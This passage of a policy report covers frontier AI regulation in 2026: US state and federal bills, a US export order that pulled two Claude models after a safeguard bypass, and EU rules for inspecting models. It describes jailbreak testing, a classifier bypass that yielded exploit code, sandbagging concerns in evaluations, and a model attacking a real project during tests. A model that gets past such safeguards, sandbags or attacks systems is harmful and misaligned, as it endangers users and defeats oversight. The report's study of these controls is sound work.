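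The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. These removed the prohibition and brought the Act closer to California's law. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

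New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The department could therefore ask for more information than California does, but the Act does not give it an express power to take a model off the market.

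Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) suggests the three laws could become a national standard in practice, but warns that a 2025 executive order by President Donald Trump may lead to challenges to some state AI laws.

### Washington has several bills but no law

In October 2023 US President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

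Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers give security agencies early access to their models for up to 30 days. It is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), reports that the later agreement under which six companies will hire safety auditors is also nonbinding.

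The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions about their business even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions. This power covers consumer protection and does not include a right to test models.

Members of Congress have tried to go further since at least September 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory federal testing programme under the Department of Energy. Developers would have had to take part before releasing an advanced system. The results would have informed a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing, according to the text on congress.wiki.

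In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combined independent audits and incident reports with a single national standard (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte). A Senate draft in September went further. It would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made dangerous releases harder to stop.

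By early December there were three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before release and before the company used them internally.
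- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence for each advanced model before its release. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would clearly cover a model its developer never releases. It would also let the government put "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues believe could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider it the strongest bill but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures, including the testing system meant to identify which models to stop, would start only after 18 months.

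The drafts have little chance of becoming law in their present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved in summer 2026 had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

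### The powers compared

The table shows the powers in force in early December 2026, except that New York's apply from January 2027.

| Place | Demand documents | Test the model | Stop supply | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes, by request | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| China | Yes | Yes, mainly its answers | Yes, before and after launch | Suspension, blocking, fines under other laws |
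| South Korea | Yes, mostly deferred | No express power | Yes, for violations, mostly deferred | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| UK | For online safety and data protection | By agreement, except some online services | For online safety and data protection | Fine of up to 10% of turnover, court-ordered blocking |
| California | Set reports | No | No | Fine of up to $1 million |
| New York | Set reports, more if its office requires them | No express power | No express power | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
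| US government | For consumer protection | By agreement | Only under other laws, such as export controls | Depends on the law |

No country in the table requires approval based on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. China requires approval but mainly checks what a chatbot writes. The British and American institutes test for hacking but cannot stop a release. The EU comes closest to combining expert tests with a power to remove models, but it can use that power only once a model is on the market.

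## June 2026: A US order takes two Claude models off the market

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology Americans may supply to foreigners, against Anthropic's two newest models. The US government had no AI law at the time that let it stop a model. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that evening. Selected US organisations regained access to one from 26 June, and the other, which had been open to the public, returned on 1 July.

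### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it considered this model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) blocked many cybersecurity questions, which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

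Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

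Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, explains that analysts disagree about Amazon's motives for telling the government, because Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models.

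Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) says Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic mentioned no such request in its statement of 12 June.

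### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or to make it available to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Under US law, anyone who wilfully breaks export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years.

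The Commerce Department usually publishes its controls as regulations that apply to every exporter. But its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS has regularly used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

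Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a technology will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would reach such services.

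The ban on foreign nationals inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague the confidential design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to China, even though the design has not left the country. The rule does not apply to sharing information with US citizens or permanent residents.

### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

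Anthropic knew little about the nationality of its users. People who open an account give an email address, and their internet connection suggests which country they are in, but neither reveals their citizenship. Users can also fake their location with a virtual private network, as the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out.

Blocking foreign connections would have kept out most people abroad, but it would not have separated an Indian student in Boston from an American roommate on the same network. Many people also reach Claude through another company's software, so Anthropic may know the company but not the person typing. Anthropic would have had to rely on thousands of business customers to check their own staff and users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told such customers to consider whether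 they needed such controls.

With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have collected identity documents or required customers to certify who was using the models. Lutnick gave it no time to do either, and a mistake could have been a crime, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running.

In the AI Act's terms, Lutnick imposed a restriction that resulted in a recall. Anthropic also used that word, objecting to "recalling a commercial model". It could carry out the recall within hours because users had no copies of the weights.

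The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing the models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that this might exclude some of the people needed to fix the weakness.

### Was using Fable 5 an export?

For the order to be lawful, Commerce probably had to show that letting someone use a model "releases" controlled technology to that person. Sending a model's weights to a laboratory in Beijing would transfer the technology itself, but a person in Beijing who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

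BIS's earlier positions make this difficult. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument, which favours the government, that access to a model may transfer some of its abilities. A foreign developer can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek of extracting abilities this way. But people can also work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version, so it would be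 odd to treat model access more strictly because distillation is possible.

Rozenshtein also suggests that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build something like a cyberattack tool. This argument is stronger for an answer with working attack code than for a harmless one. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not single out dangerous answers.

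The military intelligence regulation was also an awkward basis for a worldwide ban, since it concerns particular countries and the order applied equally to people in others, such as Canada. The government could defend the ban's scope by pointing out that a Russian agent might pose as a Canadian, but the same reasoning would support a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

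On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That does not fully answer the House members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the separate power over emerging technologies.

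Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge had ruled on whether access is an export, so Commerce can still rely on the same theory in future orders.

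### How dangerous was the weakness?

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. Kessler told the House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

The worry was reasonable in principle. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, so a broad enough bypass would have given any customer access to abilities that Anthropic thought too risky to release widely. Officials who had just learned of one weakness could not know within three days whether there were worse ones.

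Anthropic replied that this weakness was narrow. When it tested other models on the same task, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, even the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user could get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous.

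If that is right, the order took very little away from attackers, because they could have used another model. In an open letter on 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, noted that defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own code.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this particular bypass. It was judging its own product, with a lot of money at stake, but it named the models it compared, and the government has published no evaluation of its own. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why those safeguards justified an emergency order.

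Four weeks after the controls ended, Mythos 5 showed a different safety problem when it attacked a real software project during AISI's tests. This was a failure in the model's own conduct, whereas the June dispute was about people misusing the model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days earlier, with protection against political favouritism. But the company complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

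It also argued that this standard would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every developer, since nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. This is a strong objection to a rule that any jailbreak leads to a shutdown. Commerce never explained what would have been good enough, so it is unknown whether it was applying such a rule.

### What Anthropic did to get the models back

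Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei kept out of the way to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz.

In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. According to Bove, the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's own. Anthropic, which had no way to check users' nationalities, now only had to check whether their organisation was on the list. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, and it came back first. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

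Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so a customer who wants help with a bug may get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

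Anthropic announced four commitments to the government at the same time:

- give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share reports on threats before publishing them
- provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
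- help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. Lutnick mentioned a commitment to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, so it is unclear which of these promises he had demanded, or whether there were others. When the Garante suspended its order against ChatGPT in 2023, it published its conditions, so anyone could see where OpenAI fell short. Nobody outside the talks can check in the same way whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments.

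Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account of the June case, the bypass would score very low on the first criterion. The companies drew up the scale to guide their own response and proposed no threshold for an official order, though governments could use such a scale to decide when to step in.

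### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 was offline for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", most of whom could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. Legion had used Fable 5 for only three days, but it claimed that every further day without the model reduced its chances of survival, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Probably few customers depended on such a new product yet. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would probably do much more damage.

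Security teams lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Partners outside the United States waited longer because the 26 June list contained only American organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners' access with the government.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost. The order came at a bad time, because the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to about 78 per cent. The controls ended within the month and did less harm than a long standoff might have. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October.

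In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again, and that this could cause "significant reputational harm" however the dispute ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

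OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies received access on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

The administration approved a wider release on 7 July after more tests and meetings, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale two days later. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

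OpenAI could legally refuse, since President Trump's executive order of 2 June only set up voluntary reviews. But Commerce had just shut down a competitor's best product. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take the voluntary route. A request backed by that threat can delay a model much as an order would, and it leaves the company with no formal decision to challenge in court.

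It is unclear how much the threat mattered in this case. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway.

### Why the order worked so quickly

Anthropic obeyed within hours, faster than OpenAI had obeyed the Garante in 2023. It could not leave the US market as DeepSeek had left Italy's app stores, because its headquarters, managers and many of its largest customers are in the United States. Every day the models were offline also hurt its plans to sell shares. Lutnick did not have to prove his case first, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to settle before anyone tested that case.

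The US order applied wherever Anthropic had customers, whereas an EU order to withdraw a model would normally apply only to the EU market. A hospital in Lyon lost Fable 5 because of a US decision that neither the French government nor the EU could reverse.

Speed also made mistakes more likely. The government acted three days after the launch, which left little time to compare the product with its competitors, and that comparison was the main point in dispute. Commerce could have limited the damage by giving Anthropic 48 hours to add a classifier, or by controlling only the answers that worried it. If Sacks is right that officials had already asked for a fix and been refused, they had better reason to issue a broad order.

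### Secret reasons and suspicion of unequal treatment

Commerce did not publish the letter of 12 June, so outside lawyers had to guess which law it relied on until Bloomberg printed it four days later. Officials had good reason to keep the bypass secret, since attackers could have copied it. But it would not have helped attackers to know the legal basis, the standard Fable 5 had failed or what Anthropic had to do to get the model back on the market.

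Due process generally requires a government to tell people the case against them and let them answer it. Anthropic at least met with officials, but its customers had no warning and could appeal only to a court. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all.

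The secrecy was especially damaging because the government was already feuding with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department then designated it a "supply-chain risk". Two days after Lutnick's letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that events were proving the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

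Some evidence also suggests that the order was about safety. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the administration soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model that an Axios source described as "Mythos-like". Commerce also lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if the aim were to punish Anthropic. Still, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. Anthropic's alleged refusal to act may explain the difference, but the public cannot check this without a record of what officials asked for and when.

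Courts have since disagreed about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In August a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Neither ruling concerns the export order, but they show that the suspicion of political motives persuaded at least one court in a related dispute.

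If Commerce had published which abilities and weaknesses it would not accept, outsiders could more easily have tested the suspicion by checking whether GPT-5.5 met the same standard. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this within its existing system, by listing the technical features of the models that concern it in a public category for newly controlled items. Developers could then check their own models before release. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but kept it secret.

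## July 2026: The Commission sets rules for inspecting a model

On 20 July 2026, the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets out how it will evaluate general-purpose AI models and prepare fines against their providers. An implementing regulation contains detailed rules for carrying out a law that the European Parliament and the member states have already passed. This one took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission published its procedure before it had a case, whereas the US Commerce Department had stopped two models in June under a procedure that few people knew existed.

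The Commission had published a draft in March and invited comments. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, set out its objections in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute mostly wanted stronger powers, as Uuk (2026) explains in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

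### The decision to demand access

Suppose again that the AI Office suspects GPT-5 will help with cyberattacks if users phrase their prompts cleverly, and that OpenAI's documents don't show whether it will. The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access to the model. Article 2 of the Regulation requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and a deadline. The decision may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before the model answers) and throughput (how many queries it can handle in a given time).

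Slow access to a model could make an evaluation impractical. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes ten minutes, the test will last about 208 days if OpenAI allows only one run at a time, or about two days if it allows 100 at once.

With a precise decision, OpenAI also knows what it has to hand over and has specific terms to challenge. But the Regulation has no procedure for contesting those terms before the deadline. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, raised this problem in March, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). OpenAI would have to ask the EU courts to suspend the decision while they heard its case.

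### What testers can ask for

The Regulation lists several kinds of access. In the GPT-5 case, testers could use them as follows:

- Through an API, they could send prompts as a customer would and see whether the safeguards hold.
- In the source code, they could check how OpenAI's filters connect to the model and whether some requests bypass them.
- With the weights, they could train the model further to find out what it would do for someone who had removed its safeguards.
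- On the hosting infrastructure, they could confirm that they were testing the same version that customers use.
- With access to the "system state", they could pause an agent halfway through a task, change what it had stored and see whether it then behaved differently.

Testers who can inspect the servers may also find weak security. Although Article 93 does not cover the Act's cybersecurity duty, the Commission could then request better protection as a way to reduce systemic risk.

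The Regulation also mentions "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". CCIA Europe called this a dangerous precedent that went far beyond similar EU laws. AI & Partners objected that the standard would vary between companies, since one may let most engineers handle the weights while another allows only a few people to do so. That is true, but the standard also makes it hard for a provider to claim that a form of access is impossible when its own staff use it every day.

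The final text says that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is close to the wording AI & Partners had proposed. An evaluation of GPT-5's hacking abilities would therefore not justify access to everything OpenAI's employees can see. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to go beyond API access only when necessary. The Regulation does not require this, although a court might expect the Commission to explain why it needed the model's weights.

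Uuk defends deep access by citing METR's test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that the test was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately performed badly without METR noticing. Uuk also asked for an explicit right to test versions without safeguards, but the Commission did not add one. The Commission can still request such a version as employee-level access if OpenAI's staff have one. If they don't, testers with the weights can try to train the safeguards away.

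Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" the evaluation. Testers need to send many queries and repeatedly ask for attack code, but AI companies commonly limit how many queries a customer can send and suspend accounts that keep asking for such code. The word "materially" leaves room for dispute, for example if OpenAI let testers use the weights only in a secure room at its offices and the Commission thought this made the work too slow.

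### Switching off the provider's logs

Providers usually log who uses a model and what they ask it. The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Without this power, OpenAI could watch the test. It might see 500 prompts that got past GPT-5's safeguards, train the model to refuse those prompts and pass a second test without fixing the underlying weakness. Uuk supported the provision for this reason.

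CCIA Europe wanted it removed. It argued that logs are a basic security measure, that the AI Act requires providers to protect models with systemic risk, and that other laws may require records. It suggested protecting the Commission's secrecy with a controlled test environment instead. The security concern is serious, because if a thief used a tester's password to copy the weights, OpenAI might have no record of the theft.

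The Commission kept the power but changed "disable and remove" to "disable". Since the provider only has to switch off what is necessary, OpenAI could perhaps still record when a tester connected and how much data left its servers, but not the tester's prompts. The Commission would need to keep full records of its own, like those Britain's AISI used to reconstruct its July incident, but the Regulation does not require this.

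### Choosing the experts

The AI Office can itself test GPT-5 or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 4, it can publish a call for expressions of interest and build a standing list of experts from the replies, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or award a contract under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. The standing list and the panel are the quickest options because the Commission can choose from them without a new selection procedure.

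CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel because the panel's job is to warn the Office about risky models. An expert who had voted for an alert on GPT-5 might be reluctant to find the model safe. The Commission could exclude everyone who had supported the alert, but that would rule out more than half the panel.

Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has done earlier evaluations for the Commission. It must also consider contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must declare their interests, a requirement Uuk had found missing from the draft.

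Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission assesses these protocols before it appoints an expert, but it does not have to reject an expert whose protocols are weak, although CCIA Europe had asked for a strict requirement. The Regulation also does not prevent one expert from testing models from competing companies.

OpenAI can object to an expert by sending "reasoned observations", which the draft did not allow. But the Commission may dismiss the expert on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. An objection showing only that the expert had once advised a rival would probably fail.

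### Few people are both qualified and independent

The best way to learn to test a frontier model is to work for a company that makes one, or for an organisation that such companies allow to test their models. The people with the most useful experience therefore often have ties to the providers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the Office's own safety staff.

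The Office's workshops give a rough idea of the numbers. More than 70 organisations attended one in December 2024 on evaluating models and managing risk, which the Office used to start a network of evaluators. For a workshop on 15 July 2026, the Office selected 20 organisations using criteria that included demonstrated experience of high-quality evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Nineteen took part.

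Participants in that workshop discussed a system for scoring the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators whom providers involve in their own risk assessments. The Regulation covers experts who work for the Commission, but the same organisations may want to do both kinds of work. A firm that earned most of its income from OpenAI could hardly judge GPT-5 for the Commission, but one that refused all work for providers might have little experience with the latest models.

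Other EU agencies have stricter rules on experts' conflicts of interest. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years. The European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare their interests over five years. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations, which the new Regulation does not require.

Uuk accepted that copying these rules immediately would leave too few evaluators. He proposed ignoring past ties until 2 August 2028, so that engineers could move from AI companies into evaluation, and then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. This seems sensible as long as no evaluator has current ties to a provider. The Commission has adopted neither measure, so it will have to weigh past ties case by case.

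It also did not adopt his proposal to make experts wait 12 months after an evaluation before joining a provider. An expert could therefore finish testing GPT-5 and take a job at OpenAI the next week. The expert would still have to keep the Commission's secrets, but might write a milder report in the hope of getting such a job.

### After the tests

The Regulation does not specify how long an evaluation should last or what the experts' report must contain. Uuk wanted longer evaluations for complex models and models with systemic risk, and a right to extend them. The Commission can still allow longer evaluations and extensions in each access decision.

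If the experts confirmed that GPT-5 helped with attacks, the Commission could open a structured dialogue with OpenAI, request measures under Article 93 or begin proceedings for a fine. OpenAI would have no right to see the Commission's file until it received preliminary findings in those proceedings, so it might have to respond to a request for measures without seeing the full test results.

The public might see even less, because the Regulation contains no duty to publish anything about an evaluation. Uuk asked for summaries with trade secrets removed, so that journalists, researchers and the European Parliament could judge the Office's work. The Commission would have to leave out the prompts that worked, since attackers could copy them, but it could publish what it tested, what access it received and what it concluded.

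### Interim measures

If an evaluation uncovers an urgent danger, the Commission can act before the final report. Article 5(3) lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence shows a breach at first sight.

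If GPT-5 wrote working code to shut down hospital computers during testing, and the documents showed that OpenAI had never properly assessed this risk, the Commission could order OpenAI to stop offering the model in the EU while the tests continue. It would not have to prove the breach conclusively first.

This power requires a breach, so it is narrower than Article 93, whose wording allows a withdrawal without one. But interim measures have no maximum length, unlike urgent measures under the GDPR, which last at most three months.

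CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to create this power. Under the EU treaties, an implementing regulation can specify how to apply a law but cannot add to it. The AI Act authorises the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. It does not mention interim measures against model providers, and an order issued before proceedings begin does not clearly fit either category. Legislators did include the power to order interim measures in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on large online platforms.

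The Commission can reply that it already had the power in substance. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and Article 94 lets it act before hearing the provider in urgent cases. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes how the Commission would use these powers quickly. But Article 5(3) provides for orders rather than requests, and the Act's grounds for a fine include ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but not defying an interim order. The Commission would be safer basing any urgent order on Article 93 as well. The order might then survive even if a court refused to apply Article 5(3), and the Commission could fine a provider that ignored it.

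CCIA Europe also wanted a right to be heard for providers and a requirement to prove a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission added neither to Article 5(3). Article 94 probably gives providers a hearing already, although in urgent cases it may come after the order. CCIA Europe also warned that an order could disrupt many products built on the model. That concern is fair, since customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had experienced such disruption in June.

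Uuk, by contrast, criticised the power as too limited, calling it arbitrary to allow interim measures only before proceedings open. The Commission may discover a new danger later, during a long investigation. It could then still make an urgent request under Article 93, but the limit gives it a reason to delay opening proceedings.

### How a provider can defend itself

If the Commission decides to pursue a fine, it opens proceedings and sends OpenAI its preliminary findings. OpenAI then has at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission can extend the deadline if OpenAI gives good reasons before it expires. The draft rules gave 14 days, while CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

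The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters on each. That allows 235,000 characters, or nearly 40,000 English words. Annexes with evidence do not count towards the limit if they are proportionate. CCIA Europe thought the limit too rigid for technical cases.

The Commission must give OpenAI every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out, so that OpenAI can respond. It normally shows the full, unredacted file only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom OpenAI has hired and named in advance. These advisers are not allowed to tell OpenAI what the confidential documents contain.

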